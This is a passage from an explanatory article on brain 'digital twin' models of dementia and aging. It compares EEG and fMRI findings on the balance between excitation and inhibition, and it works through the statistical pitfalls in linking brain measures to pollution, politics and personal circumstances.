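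Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from EEG. They fitted their model first to 95 of their 332 participants, 31 with Alzheimer's, 18 with behavioural frontotemporal dementia and 46 healthy. They used the Jansen-Rit equations with a homeostatic rule, much as in the later EEG study described above, and gave each diagnosis its own average structural map. Then they varied two numbers, the global coupling and the target firing rate, and looked for the pair that brought the simulation closest to the average EEG features of each group. For healthy people, the best target was near the standard 2.5 Hz. Both patient groups needed a lower target and stronger coupling, and the target was lowest for frontotemporal dementia. The researchers call this hypoexcitation, or reduced excitation. (One summary box in the article says "hyperexcitation", but the abstract, results and discussion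 all say the reverse.)

They repeated the analysis on the other 237 participants. The best parameter values were different, but patients again needed stronger coupling and less excitation.

The researchers also damaged the healthy structural map without changing excitation. They gradually weakened the links of the regions that connect different parts of the network, while keeping each region's total connection strength the same. Viscosity rose as the damage increased. The simulated Alzheimer's group lay close to the resulting curve, so loss of connections alone might explain most of its extra viscosity. The frontotemporal group lay further from the curve, and the researchers suggest that loss of connections and changed excitation both contribute to that disease.

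*Diversity-sensitive brain clocks linked to biophysical mechanisms in aging and dementia* extended the EEG work to 1,399 people and also examined aging. In healthy people, a larger brain age gap was associated with too much excitation and some loss of structural connections. Dementia was associated with too little excitation and severe loss of connections.

The fourth study used structural and functional MRI from 1,084 healthy adults. *From Biophysical Mechanisms of Brain Clocks to Biobehavioral Age Gaps* (Ibáñez, 2025) reports that people whose brains seemed to be aging faster had weaker coupling between regions and stronger inhibition.

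| Study | Recording | People | Faster brain aging | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moguilner and colleagues | fMRI | 414 patients and healthy people | | Less inhibition |
| Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues | EEG | 332 patients and healthy people | | Less excitation |
| *Diversity-sensitive brain clocks* | EEG | 1,399 patients and healthy people | More excitation | Less excitation |
| Ibáñez | fMRI | 1,084 healthy people | More inhibition | |

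### Why the results point in different directions

In the EEG models, the balance between excitation and inhibition shifts towards excitation in aging and towards inhibition in dementia. The fMRI models show the opposite shift in both cases. If biology alone were responsible, the direction of each change should at least be the same in EEG and fMRI. This suggests that part of the difference comes from the methods.

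One likely reason is that the studies adjusted different numbers. The EEG model represents reduced excitation as a lower target firing rate, which it reaches by adding inhibition. The fMRI study of 414 people inferred that patients had lost inhibition, so the two findings can't both describe the same regions at the same time.

The parameters can also compensate for one another. In the EEG model, the input a region receives from the others depends on the global coupling multiplied by their firing rates. If the target firing rate drops from 2.5 to 2.0 Hz, the coupling has to rise by 25% to keep the average input the same. The stronger coupling that Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues found in patients may therefore partly make up for the lower firing rate. It doesn't necessarily mean that patients' brain regions are better connected, which would be surprising in a disease that destroys connections.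 This identifiability problem affects comparisons between studies as much as those between people.

Other measurements can narrow the choice. *Whole-brain modeling of the differential influences of amyloid-beta and tau* used PET scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects, to map the two Alzheimer's proteins in each patient group. In its version of the DMF model, the amount of each protein in a region changes how strongly the excitatory and inhibitory populations respond to input. Fitting the model to fMRI data sets the size of each effect. Altered activity in a region must therefore be explained by the proteins present there, though the model assumes that their influence follows the same simple rule everywhere.

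EEG and fMRI also measure different things. In Alzheimer's disease, the brain's electrical rhythms slow down, and an EEG model has to reproduce this. An fMRI model doesn't, because the blood's response blurs out the rhythms. Researchers who use EEG models also disagree about what causes the slowing. Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues acknowledge that others have attributed it to too much excitation. In *A multi-scale model explains oscillatory slowing and neuronal hyperactivity in Alzheimer’s disease*, toxic proteins spread through a simulated brain, and the local damage they cause changes its rhythms.

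The choice of statistic also matters. *Source space connectomics of neurodegeneration: One-metric approach does not fit all* compared several measures of EEG connectivity in the two dementias. Most of the connections that helped to separate patients from healthy people were weaker in patients. In behavioural frontotemporal dementia, however, connectivity was lower for the alpha rhythm but unchanged for beta. Earlier results for this disease were scarce and less consistent, according to the study.

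The studies also differ in whether they change one number for the whole brain or change it region by region. Suppose that in a brain of 80 regions, 20 fire 1 Hz too fast and the other 60 fire 0.5 Hz too slowly. The average is 0.125 Hz below normal, so a model with a single target rate might make this brain look slightly underactive even though a quarter of its regions are overactive. Moguilner and colleagues looked at separate regions and found reduced inhibition in the damaged ones. Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues used one target for all regions, though they note that overexcited and underexcited regions can exist together in Alzheimer's.

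*Model-based whole-brain perturbational landscape of neurodegenerative diseases* gives another reason to model regions separately. It used simpler equations, without excitatory and inhibitory populations, and let each region's dynamics depend on a map. Maps of where each disease destroys tissue were among the best fits, and a map from Parkinson's disease fitted less well. The location of tissue loss therefore provides useful information about how activity changes.

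In the 2024 EEG study, the Alzheimer's patients also differed from the healthy group in average age (74 versus 67) and education (10 versus 13 years). If aging changes the excitation-inhibition balance, as the other studies suggest, the seven-year age difference could account for some of the effect. The researchers matched a smaller subset for age, sex and education and could still tell patients from healthy people using EEG features, but this comparison did not test the inferred loss of excitation. The two EEG studies also come from the same research network and use similar methods, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent results would be.

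### Disease stage and the laboratory evidence

Experiments on animals have shown directly that neurons can be overactive in Alzheimer's-like disease. In *Clusters of hyperactive neurons near amyloid plaques in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* (2008), Busche and colleagues used a microscope to watch individual neurons in the cortex of living mice bred to develop amyloid plaques. They found that 29% of the neurons were less active than normal and 21% were more active. All the overactive neurons were close to plaques, and their overactivity seemed to come from a relative loss of inhibition.

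A whole-brain model can't represent this mixture of overactive and silent neurons because it works with regional averages. If the two balanced out, the region would look normal. The mouse experiment also doesn't show which whole-brain model is right, since a region can contain a few overactive clusters and still be underactive overall.

In people, Alzheimer's disease raises the risk of epileptic seizures, which is consistent with too much excitation. There is less evidence of overexcitation in frontotemporal dementia. *Subject-specific features of excitation/inhibition profiles in neurodegenerative diseases* reports that researchers suspect that overexcitation plays an important role in the origin of both diseases and of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which affects the nerves that control movement. *Model-based whole-brain perturbational landscape of neurodegenerative diseases* cites work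 with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse through the skull activates the cortex. In patients with behavioural frontotemporal dementia, imbalances between excitation and inhibition were related to both negative symptoms, such as apathy, and positive symptoms, which are behaviours the illness adds.

Many researchers reconcile the evidence by attributing it to different stages of the disease. As Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues describe it, amyloid and tau first make neurons overactive, years before symptoms. This overactivity then damages and kills neurons, and the brain becomes underactive, uses less energy and produces slower rhythms.

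Simulations show that this sequence can work in principle. *Bridging Scales in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review, describes a model by de Haan and colleagues in which connections weaken if they carry a lot of activity for a long time. In the simulation, activity and functional connectivity rose, as they seem to do in mild cognitive impairment or mild Alzheimer's, and then the network degenerated. The most highly connected regions were especially vulnerable. However, the researchers built the link between activity and damage into the model, so the simulation can't be evidence that overactivity causes damage in people.

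The stage explanation also fits poorly with two of the results above. All the patients in the 2024 EEG study had early or mild dementia, yet the article suggests that its own finding fits the middle and advanced stages, and that other models found overexcitation because they represent preclinical and early disease. Early dementia can come many years after the first protein deposits, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. The fMRI study is a larger problem. If inhibition falls first and excitation fails later, patients who have been ill for longer should show less overexcitation, but Moguilner and colleagues found a greater loss of inhibition in them.

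The two could be combined if inhibitory and excitatory neurons both die, and the balance in each region depends on which die faster. The twins could help here because they cover mild cognitive impairment as well as dementia, and describe activity level and variability as well as balance. A region with little excitation and little inhibition could have a normal balance but unusually low activity, which measuring balance alone would miss. But to separate the stages properly, researchers would have to scan the same people repeatedly, starting before their symptoms began.

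### From groups to individual patients

Even a clear difference between groups may be a poor basis for diagnosis. In the second part of the 2024 EEG study, beta viscosity was 0.55 standard deviations higher in Alzheimer's patients than in healthy people, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But if both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between their averages would classify only 61% of people correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

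Combining measures works better. Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues trained a program to separate patients from healthy people using 12 EEG features. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random patient above a random healthy person. The score was 0.999 for both dementias in the first group of participants, but the researchers had chosen the features partly by how much they differed between patients and healthy people in that group. In the second group, the score was 0.957 for frontotemporal dementia and 0.883 for Alzheimer's.

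If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.883 roughly corresponds to a test that detects 80% of patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people. Suppose a clinic used such a test on 1,000 older people, 50 of whom had Alzheimer's. It would identify 40 of them and wrongly flag 190 others, so only 17% of the people with a positive result would have the disease. Doctors also usually need to distinguish Alzheimer's from frontotemporal degeneration, depression or the effects of medication, rather than from perfect health, and often in people who have more than one problem.

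Patients with the same diagnosis also differ widely. *Characterizing the heterogeneity of neurodegenerative diseases through EEG normative modeling* charted how EEG measures change with age in healthy people over 40, like a growth chart for children's height, and then compared individual patients with the chart. People with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's deviated from it in such different ways that the study casts doubt on the usual comparison of patients with controls. Some individual deviations were related to clinical assessments, so a personal profile may be more useful than a group average. A twin might be useful in the same way if its values are repeatable.

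Predicting decline is a separate task, and the twin team has not yet tested whether its models can predict change over time. *Brain clocks capture diversity and disparities in aging and dementia* found that the average brain age gap is larger in people with mild cognitive impairment than in healthy people, and larger still in those with Alzheimer's. But the average for people with mild cognitive impairment could reflect a moderate increase in all of them, or a large increase in those who already have early Alzheimer's and none in the rest. Researchers would need to follow these people over time to find out which is true.

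A difference in excitation-inhibition balance could be a cause of dementia, a result of it, or the brain's attempt to compensate for it. If neurons become overactive and the brain responds by strengthening inhibition, a scan taken afterwards might make excess inhibition look like the problem. A drug that reduced inhibition would then make the overactivity worse.

Medication is another possible cause. Many people with Alzheimer's take drugs that raise levels of the chemical messenger acetylcholine, or memantine, which blocks the NMDA receptors that produce slow excitation in the DMF equations. Antidepressants are common in frontotemporal dementia. If patients took such drugs before their scans, the drugs could explain some of the difference between their twins and those of healthy people.

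## How the twins relate to pollution, politics and personal circumstances

The team compared the twins with indicators of the participants' surroundings in ten domains and found associations with brain features in seven. The most prominent were with democratic conditions (which 张 calls "free choice"), soil and water quality, and air pollution. A separate analysis of data on individuals showed associations with access to healthcare, childhood experiences and finances. 张 reports that the main results held after the adjustments described earlier, including those for diagnosis, country and scanner.

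The public accounts don't give the size or direction of these associations, so twins of people from polluted places might have had either more or less excitation than others. The size matters because, with 6,986 independent people, even a correlation of 0.03 would be statistically significant by the usual test, although it would account for less than a thousandth of the variation between people.

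Seven domains out of ten is far more than chance should produce, because a valid test with the usual 5% threshold would flag only about one in twenty domains unrelated to the brain. But the domains overlap. Countries with free elections also tend to have cleaner water and air, so the seven associations could reflect only one, two or three underlying differences between countries.

### Figures for a place and figures for a person

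An indicator of democracy, such as free elections, has the same value for everyone in a country, but researchers can measure air pollution for a country, a city or a street, or with a monitor that a person carries. The public accounts of the twin study don't give the size of the area each indicator covers. Ibáñez and his colleagues used national figures in their earlier study of 34 countries.

Suppose a country's air contains an average of 20 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. One participant lives beside a motorway and breathes air with 40, while another lives in a hill village and breathes air with 8. A national indicator assigns 20 to both, so it can't explain any difference between their twins.

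A comparison of countries can even suggest the opposite of the relationship that holds among people within each country. For example, three people in country A might breathe 5, 10 and 15 units of pollution and have twins that score 4, 3 and 2, where a higher score means further from the healthy pattern. Three people in country B might breathe 15, 20 and 25 units and have twins that score 6, 5 and 4. Country B has dirtier air on average and a worse average score, 5 against 3. Yet within each country, the people who breathe the dirtiest air have the healthiest twins. This could happen if wealthier people in both countries live in polluted city centres near good hospitals, and something other than air harms everyone in country B. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups.

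In *The Patterning of Exposures Among Aging Populations in Eight Nations*, Clements (2025) found that particulate matter and ozone differ more between countries than within them. The median particulate level was 52.8 micrograms per cubic metre in India and 7.6 in the United States. Green space and nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from traffic, vary more within countries. A national figure is therefore a fair guide to how much particulate matter someone in India breathes, but a poor guide to how much green space they live near.

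Accurate personal measurements wouldn't be enough to tell how a particular person will age either. Hernandez and Ibanez (2025) point out in *Expotype–phenotype resilience and multimodal aging clocks* that people age very differently even under comparable pressures.

The team's individual data on healthcare, childhood and money avoid the ecological fallacy. The public accounts don't describe the questions participants answered, but *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging* uses a score that covers similar topics, combining education, food insecurity, finances, access to healthcare and early-life experiences. People with worse scores tended to have speech typical of someone older. The correlation was 0.22 in size, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. It was stronger in healthy people (0.28) than in those with Alzheimer's (0.13), and the study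 found none in people with mild cognitive impairment or frontotemporal dementia.

Illness can also change the answers. People with memory loss may misremember their childhood, or a relative may answer for them. Frontotemporal degeneration often begins while people are still working, and they can lose their jobs and savings because of it. A link between poverty and an unusual twin could then mean that the disease caused the poverty.

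### Why 6,986 people can count as about 307

People in the same country share schools, hospitals, food and often a scanner, so their twins probably resemble one another slightly more than they resemble twins from elsewhere. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the within-country correlation $\rho$, the share of total variation that lies between countries. It is the same ratio as the ICC used earlier for repeated scans, with countries in place of people.

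The team hasn't made the value for its twins public, so the following example rests on three assumptions:

- The within-country correlation is 0.05, so 5% of the variation lies between countries and 95% between people in the same country.
- The 16 countries supplied equal numbers of people, about 437 each.
- Everyone in a country has the same value of the indicator.

Set the total variance of some twin measure to 1. Averaging over 437 people shrinks the 0.95 that comes from individual differences to about 0.002. It doesn't shrink the 0.05 that comes from the country, because all 437 people share it. The variance of a country's average is therefore about 0.052, and averaging 16 countries brings it down to 0.00326. A sample of unrelated people would reach the same precision with $1/0.00326$, or about 307 people. The general formula, with $n$ people in groups of $m$, is

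$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{6986}{1+435.6\times0.05}\approx307$$

The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation:

| Within-country correlation | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,986 |
| 0.01 | 1,304 |
| 0.05 | 307 |
| 0.10 | 157 |

Scanning more people in the same countries would hardly help. With a within-country correlation of 0.05, doubling the sample to 13,972 would raise the effective sample size from 307 to only 313, and it could not exceed 320 with 16 countries. Spreading the original 6,986 people over 32 countries would raise it to 589. If a few countries supplied most of the scans, the effective sample size would be lower than 307.

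Ignoring the clustering would make the estimates look almost five times as precise as they were. Under the assumptions above, about two-thirds of national indicators unrelated to the brain would then look statistically significant. The problem is much smaller for the individual data, because finances and childhoods differ within a country, so researchers can compare people who live in the same one.

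### Wealth, recruitment and the meaning of "adjusted for country"

Correctly allowing for clustering does not solve the problem of confounding, in which a third factor influences both the exposure and the brain. National wealth is the obvious candidate. Richer countries tend to have cleaner water, longer schooling and better treatment for high blood pressure. Their hospitals can also afford newer scanners, which may change the fitted twins.

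Recruitment can also vary by country. One university might advertise for healthy volunteers and attract mostly graduates, while another recruits the relatives of its patients. In a country with few specialists, people may not get an Alzheimer's diagnosis until the disease is well advanced. Their twins would then be further from the healthy pattern than those of patients elsewhere. Adjusting for diagnosis wouldn't correct this, since both groups have the same diagnosis.

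Wealth can also confound comparisons within a country. *Multi‐Omic Associations of Epigenetic Age Acceleration* estimated aging from chemical marks on DNA and found associations with neighbourhood crime, green space and average education. According to the study, socioeconomic status may strongly confound these associations. Money influences both where people live and what they eat, and the study describes diet as the more likely contributor to slower aging.

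The twin team adjusted for country, but the public statements don't describe the statistical model, so it's unclear whether the adjustment removes all of this.

One common method gives every country its own baseline. This removes the influence of anything that all participants in a country share, including national wealth, but also the influence of the national indicators. Suppose pollution is 10 in country A and 20 in country B, and the average score on a twin measure is 2 in A and 3 in B. These figures are exactly what we would see with baselines of 2 and 3 and no effect of pollution, with baselines of 1 and 1 and an effect of 0.1 per unit of pollution, or with baselines of 12 and 23 and an effect of −1 per unit. The data therefore can't show whether pollution is harmful or beneficial. Separate baselines work only if the indicator varies within countries, for example because the team used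 regional figures or people had their scans in different years.

A multilevel model treats the countries as a sample from a wider range of possible countries. It assumes their baselines scatter around a common trend and tests whether the indicator explains part of the scatter. The model accounts for clustering and can estimate the effect of a national indicator. But it still compares rich countries with poor ones, so wealth can confound the result unless the researchers add it to the model.

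Differences between countries could distort the associations with pollution and politics. The risk would be fairly low if the team used separate baselines and regional figures, but much higher if it used a multilevel model and national figures. How the team adjusted for the scanner matters too. A scanner normally stays in one country, so giving each scanner its own baseline also removes everything that people in that country share.

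### Brain aging in 34 countries

Much of the team's case that the environment matters comes from earlier work with larger samples. *Researchers show physical and social environmental exposures shape biological brain age worldwide* (2026), a statement from Trinity College Dublin, describes a study of 18,701 people in 34 countries (35 in the article title it quotes), published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026. About a third of the participants had mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, according to *Global Study Links Environment and Social Conditions to Brain Aging* (Spichak, 2026). The researchers estimated each person's brain age gap from scans and compared the gaps with 73 national indicators of air pollution, climate, green space, water quality, inequality and political conditions.

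The indicators together explained up to 15 times more of the variation in brain aging than any single one. Physical conditions such as pollution and extreme temperatures were mainly associated with changes in brain structure, and social conditions with changes in brain function. In a Springer Nature Communities post, *Why dementia prevention falls short when we ignore the exposome*, members of the team write that cumulative exposure raised the likelihood of accelerated brain aging three to nine times. In some cases the effect was larger than that of a neurodegenerative diagnosis.

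The importance of "fifteen times" depends on how much of the variation the best single indicator explained. Fifteen times as much would be 3% if that indicator explained 0.2%, but 30% if it explained 2%.

Using 73 indicators for 34 countries also creates a problem. If each country has one value per indicator, a simple linear model needs only 33 unrelated indicators, which could be random numbers, to reproduce any set of 34 country averages exactly, including differences that come from scanners or recruitment. A model with many indicators will therefore explain more than a model with one, even if none of them affects the brain. Researchers can guard against this by fitting the model to some countries and testing its predictions in others. Testing it on new people from the same countries is a much weaker check, because the model was already fitted to their countries' averages.

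A diagnosis is a single label with a few possible values, whereas a combination of 73 indicators gives a model many more ways to fit the data. The combination could therefore be more strongly associated with brain aging than a dementia diagnosis is, even if the conditions it measures do no more damage than dementia.

Hernán Hernández, one of the researchers, told Spichak that the results are associations that increase risk, and that the exposures may make the brain vulnerable without directly causing disease. Caleb Finch, a gerontologist at the University of Southern California who wasn't involved, regards the study as a foundation for larger ones on how genes and environment interact.

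### Aging in 40 countries

*Biobehavioral Age Gaps as a Global Index to Assess Disparities* (Ibanez, 2025) used surveys instead of brain scans and had a much larger sample, 161,981 people with an average age of 67. The researchers trained a program to estimate a person's age from factors that protect health, such as good memory, physical independence and education, and from risks such as heart disease, diabetes and poor hearing or sight. The biobehavioural age gap is this estimate minus the person's actual age.

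Springer Nature Communities' *The rush of aging on the winds of change* reports that Europe had the healthiest profiles. Science Media Centre Spain's *A global study shows that physical, social and political factors influence ageing* (2025) reports that aging was faster in low-income countries, and that slower aging was associated with better air quality, greater economic and gender equality, and free elections.

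Part of this pattern could come from how the researchers built the measure. Because it counts education as protective, two 70-year-olds with the same health and memory can have different estimated ages if one left school at 11 and the other went to university. Countries with little schooling will therefore tend to have larger age gaps. These countries also tend to be poorer and less equal, so some of the association between inequality and "aging" would exist even if inequality had no effect on anyone's body.

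Springer Nature Communities' *Computational approaches to link environment and aging* describes a second part of the study, in which the researchers followed 21,631 people in Latin America, Europe and Asia, and a separate group of 5,431 in South Africa. Unlike a single round of scans, repeated measurements can show whether people in worse conditions decline faster or only start from a lower level. They don't remove confounding, because poorer people may decline faster for reasons unrelated to the indicator.

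Carmen Rodríguez-Blázquez, an epidemiologist at Spain's Carlos III Health Institute, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study was thorough and of high quality. She added that researchers have no agreed way to measure the biobehavioural age gap. The study could include only factors that the surveys covered, so it left out social support and access to healthcare. Poorer countries generally have poorer data, which can exclude them from such research.

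### 193 exposures and dementia in the UK

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead studied one country, using detailed data on individuals and a diagnosis as the outcome. In *Exposome‐wide association study and predictive risk score for incident Alzheimer's disease*, they analysed 499,992 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running British health project. The volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010, when they were 40 to 69 years old and had no dementia diagnosis. Over a median of 15.3 years, 8,881 developed dementia, including 4,000 with Alzheimer's.

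The researchers tested 193 exposures one at a time, adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, overall health, assessment centre and *APOE*, the gene with the strongest known influence on common Alzheimer's. With so many tests, the usual 5% threshold would produce about ten false alarms, so they divided it by 193. An exposure then passed only if chance would produce such a strong relation less than once in 3,800 tests. Seventy-six exposures passed, 45 of them linked to a higher risk of dementia and 31 to a lower risk.

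Li and colleagues report the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 1.76 for never eating eggs means that, at any point in the follow-up, people who never ate them developed dementia at 1.76 times the rate of otherwise similar people who did.

| Exposure | Compared with | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Never eating eggs | Eating eggs | 1.76 |
| Being unemployed | Being employed | 1.72 |
| Renting a home | Owning one | 1.64 |
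| Financial difficulties | None | 1.39 |
| Number of medicines | 2.67 fewer | 1.19 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air | 9.7 micrograms per cubic metre less | 1.08 |
| Time at a computer | 1.37 hours a day less | 0.86 |
| Living with a partner | Other living arrangements | 0.78 |

These ratios can't be used to rank the causes of dementia, because the one for eggs compares people who eat them with people who never do, while the one for nitrogen dioxide covers a moderate difference in air quality. A difference three times as large, or 29 micrograms, would give a ratio of about 1.26. The absolute change is small either way. About 18 in every 1,000 participants developed dementia, and a ratio of 1.08 would raise that to about 19. Across a whole population, though, even one more case per 1,000 people adds up to many cases.

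The result for eggs also shows that a strong association may have an uninteresting explanation. Some people avoid eggs because a doctor has warned them about cholesterol, or because illness has already changed their diet. The number of medicines a person took was the best single predictor of dementia in the study's risk model, and Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the illnesses that people take them for. The 76 associations are also not 76 separate causes, since unemployment, renting and financial difficulties often occur in the same household.

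Early illness can by itself create an association between an activity and dementia, a problem called reverse causation. In the years between the first brain changes and a diagnosis, people may give up activities they find harder. Suppose that using a computer has no effect on dementia, and that 500 of 1,000 people use one. Forty of the 1,000 have undetected early disease, including 20 of the computer users. Before the study begins, 10 of those 20 find the computer confusing and stop using it. The study then starts with 490 users, 10 of whom will develop dementia, and 510 non-users, 30 of whom will. The risk is 2% for users and almost 6% for non-users, so computer use seems to protect the brain even though it has no effect.

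The UK results contain signs of reverse causation. Poor sleep and low mood were most strongly related to dementia in the early years of follow-up, and the apparent benefit of exercise also faded with time, as one would expect if some volunteers were already ill when they joined. Li and colleagues say that researchers still need to rule out reverse causation and confounding. A common check is to exclude everyone diagnosed in the first five or ten years and see whether the association remains, although this can fail for diseases that develop very slowly.

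Reverse causation is less likely to explain the link with air pollution, because a person's early dementia doesn't change the air in their street. It could still play a part if people move when they become ill. Confounding is the greater concern, since poorer people often live on busier roads.

Adding the exposures modestly improved dementia prediction. A model based on age, sex, ethnicity, general health and *APOE* ranked a person who later developed dementia above one who didn't 67.8% of the time, compared with 71.8% when the exposures were included. The volunteers were healthier, wealthier and more often White than the British population, and the researchers recorded exposures only once. Because everyone lived under the same national government, the researchers also couldn't test the association with democratic conditions found in the twin study.

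### From "associated" to cause

Some news reports dropped the distinction between association and cause. In a subheading of *Estudio chileno creó 7.000 cerebros digitales "gemelos" para investigar la mente humana* (2026), the Chilean broadcaster Cooperativa writes that the team "confirmed" the impact of pollution, healthcare, childhood and finances. Vázquez lists pollution among the factors that influence brain activity, while 张 uses only the word "associated".

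Trinity College Dublin, like journalists, used stronger words in its statement on the 40-country study. The statement's headline, *Political instability, environmental conditions, and social inequality accelerate aging*, is plainly causal, and Hernández says in it that environmental and political conditions leave "measurable fingerprints".

The researchers have reasons to take the associations seriously. According to Trinity College Dublin, the pattern in the 34-country study was consistent across different brain measures, clinical groups and long-term assessments. It also appeared in healthy people, in whom dementia is unlikely to have caused it by making them poorer. A person's illness cannot change national indicators such as elections or soil quality, so the main alternative explanation for those associations is confounding.

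Genes do not fully determine who develops dementia, so the environment may also matter. Gong and Zaninotto (2025) note in *Integrating Exposome into Lifecourse Understanding of Cognitive Ageing and Dementia* that some people with the high-risk form of *APOE* never develop dementia.

The team also proposes biological routes. Pollution and heat could act through inflammation in the brain, damage from reactive molecules and unhealthy blood vessels. Poverty and inequality could act through long-term stress, the immune system, and diseases of the heart and metabolism. All of these are plausible, but the route through blood vessels makes a twin harder to interpret. If polluted air stiffens the vessels, the effect could appear in a model with standard blood-flow constants as a change in excitation or inhibition. The twin would then show the wrong mechanism, even though the association with pollution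 was causal.

To show that an exposure affects the brain, researchers would need to see what happens when it changes for reasons unrelated to people's health or wealth, such as when a power station closes. Suppose a brain measure worsens by 0.16 units over five years in a city that keeps its power station, and by 0.10 in a similar city whose power station closes. The difference, 0.06, estimates the benefit of cleaner air. Comparing each city with its own past cancels out any constant difference between them in wealth, recruitment or scanner. The estimate would be wrong if something else changed at the same time, for example if the power station's workers lost their jobs.

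Randomised trials are possible for some exposures. Researchers could give working air filters to half of a group of households and identical-looking dummies to the rest, then scan everyone before and after. They could run similar trials of cash payments or better access to a clinic. Such trials would last months or a few years, while dementia develops over decades, so they could show an early change in brain activity but probably not a change in the number of people who fall ill. Researchers can't randomly assign political conditions such as democracy, so the best available evidence would come from many countries whose institutions changed at different times, with repeated scans of the same people before and after.

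An easier check is to test whether pollution after a scan predicts its results. Pollution in 2026 can't have affected a scan from 2020, so if it predicts the results as well as pollution in 2015 does, the likely explanation is some lasting feature of the place, such as poverty. This works best where pollution has changed sharply, because elsewhere the figures for the two years will be nearly the same.

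## What virtual experiments could show, and how they could be tested

Virtual experiments let researchers try thousands of changes to a fitted twin without risk to anyone, although a real brain may respond differently. The team has not yet predicted how a person changes over time or after an intervention, which it calls the next decisive step. Researchers who use personal brain models to plan epilepsy surgery have made more progress on such predictions.

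### Changing one parameter

For a 70-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, for example, the researchers first simulate her fitted twin and score its activity level, variability and excitation-inhibition balance against healthy people of about 70. As before, 0 is the healthy average and one unit is the standard deviation among healthy people. The comparison group has to be the same age because, if she were compared with 25-year-olds, a change that only reversed normal aging would look like a treatment for Alzheimer's.

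Researchers then change one parameter, such as the strength of inhibition, and simulate again. Everything else stays the same, including the random numbers that supply the noise, so any difference in the results comes from that change. In the HDMF model, the homeostatic rule would undo a direct change in inhibitory strength, so they would have to switch the rule off or alter its target rate.

With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

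| Change in inhibition | Activity level | Variability | Excitation-inhibition balance | Distance from healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +2 | +2 | 3.0 |
| +10% | 0 | +2 | +1 | 2.2 |
| +15% | −0.5 | +2 | +0.5 | 2.1 |
| +20% | −1 | +2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| +30% | −2 | +2 | −1 | 3.0 |

Increasing inhibition by 15% brings the twin closest to healthy. A 20% increase corrects the balance exactly but makes activity too low, so a researcher who looked only at balance would choose too large an increase. Variability doesn't change, so no amount of extra inhibition would make this twin look healthy.

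A search across 90 regions and several parameters will almost always find some change that brings a twin closer to healthy. Researchers could test whether the same change still works by fitting a new twin to a second scan of the same patient and repeating the search.

The result also depends on parameters that the scan may not have determined. In the earlier example with two regions, their correlation was $c/a$, where $c$ is the strength of the connection and $a$ is the rate at which activity returns to its average. The correlation was 0.30 whether $c$ and $a$ were 3 and 10 per second or 6 and 20. Suppose that a drug adds 5 per second to $a$, and that the correlation in healthy people is 0.20. The drug lowers the patient's correlation to the healthy value with the first pair (3/15 = 0.20), but only 60% of the way there with the second (6/25 = 0.24). Both pairs fit the original scan equally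 well, so researchers should run a virtual experiment on every set of values that fits and report the range of results.

### From a receptor map to a drug

The team proposes adding receptor maps to the twins to simulate changes in glutamate and GABA signalling. A receptor map gives the density of one type of receptor in each brain region. It can't come from the fMRI scan. *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins* (2026) lists microscopy, tissue studies and molecular data as sources of information on receptors. In a simulation, the map would determine where a drug acts most strongly. One simple rule for a drug that strengthens inhibition is

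$$J_i^{\text{drug}}=J_i\,(1+sR_i)$$

where $R_i$ is the receptor density in region $i$, from 0 to 1, and $s$ is the overall strength of the drug's effect. If $s$ is 0.2, inhibition increases by 20% in the region with the most receptors and by 5% in a region with a quarter as many.

The map supplies $R_i$ but not $s$. To simulate a particular drug, researchers need to know how many receptors a given dose occupies and how much that strengthens the inhibitory current. They could estimate $s$ by scanning volunteers before and after a known dose and adjusting $s$ until the model reproduces the change, then test the value on other volunteers. Until they do, they can't match a 20% increase in a twin's inhibition to a dose of any drug.

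They also need to know which neurons the drug affects. GABA appears twice in the DMF equations, once where inhibitory neurons restrain excitatory ones and once where they restrain each other. Without noise or the homeostatic rule, the equations give an unconnected region a resting excitatory firing rate of 3.1 Hz. Strengthening only the first effect by 20% lowers this rate to 2.0 Hz. Strengthening both by 20% lowers it only to 2.6 Hz, because the inhibitory neurons also become less active. A map of receptor density by region doesn't show how the receptors are divided between the two types of neuron.

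Glutamate is even more complicated because the strength of excitatory synapses appears in three places in the model: connections among excitatory neurons within a region, connections to excitatory neurons in other regions, and connections to neighboring inhibitory neurons. A drug that blocks glutamate receptors therefore reduces excitation directly but also weakens the inhibition that limits it.

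If the receptor map is an average from healthy people, it may not fit patients. Dementia destroys neurons along with their receptors, so a drug might have less to act on in the regions where the map shows the strongest effect.

### From cleaner air to a parameter

The team also proposes using data from real improvements in air quality or healthcare. The twins' equations contain neither, so researchers would have to establish which parameter an improvement changes, and by how much. Suppose fine particles in a city fall by 5 micrograms per cubic metre, and over the same years its residents' average fitted inhibition rises by 0.02 more than in a similar city where the air stayed the same. The estimated link is 0.004 per microgram, so researchers would simulate a fall of 10 micrograms by raising inhibition by 0.04. The associations in the digital twin study can't supply this number, because they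 come from comparing different people at one time.

But researchers who measured this link scanned people before and after the air improved, so they already know how brain activity changed without a simulation. The twins become useful if they can predict something new, such as how brain activity would change in another city, in people with a different diagnosis, or after a larger improvement in air quality. Others could then check the prediction.

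Better healthcare is harder to translate into a change in the model because it covers so many things. Treating high blood pressure, for example, might mainly affect the blood vessels. If so, researchers should change the constants in the blood-flow equations and leave inhibition alone. If they change inhibition instead, the simulated scan might still look right, but the twin would poorly predict the effect of a drug that acts on neurons.

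### A fair test of prediction

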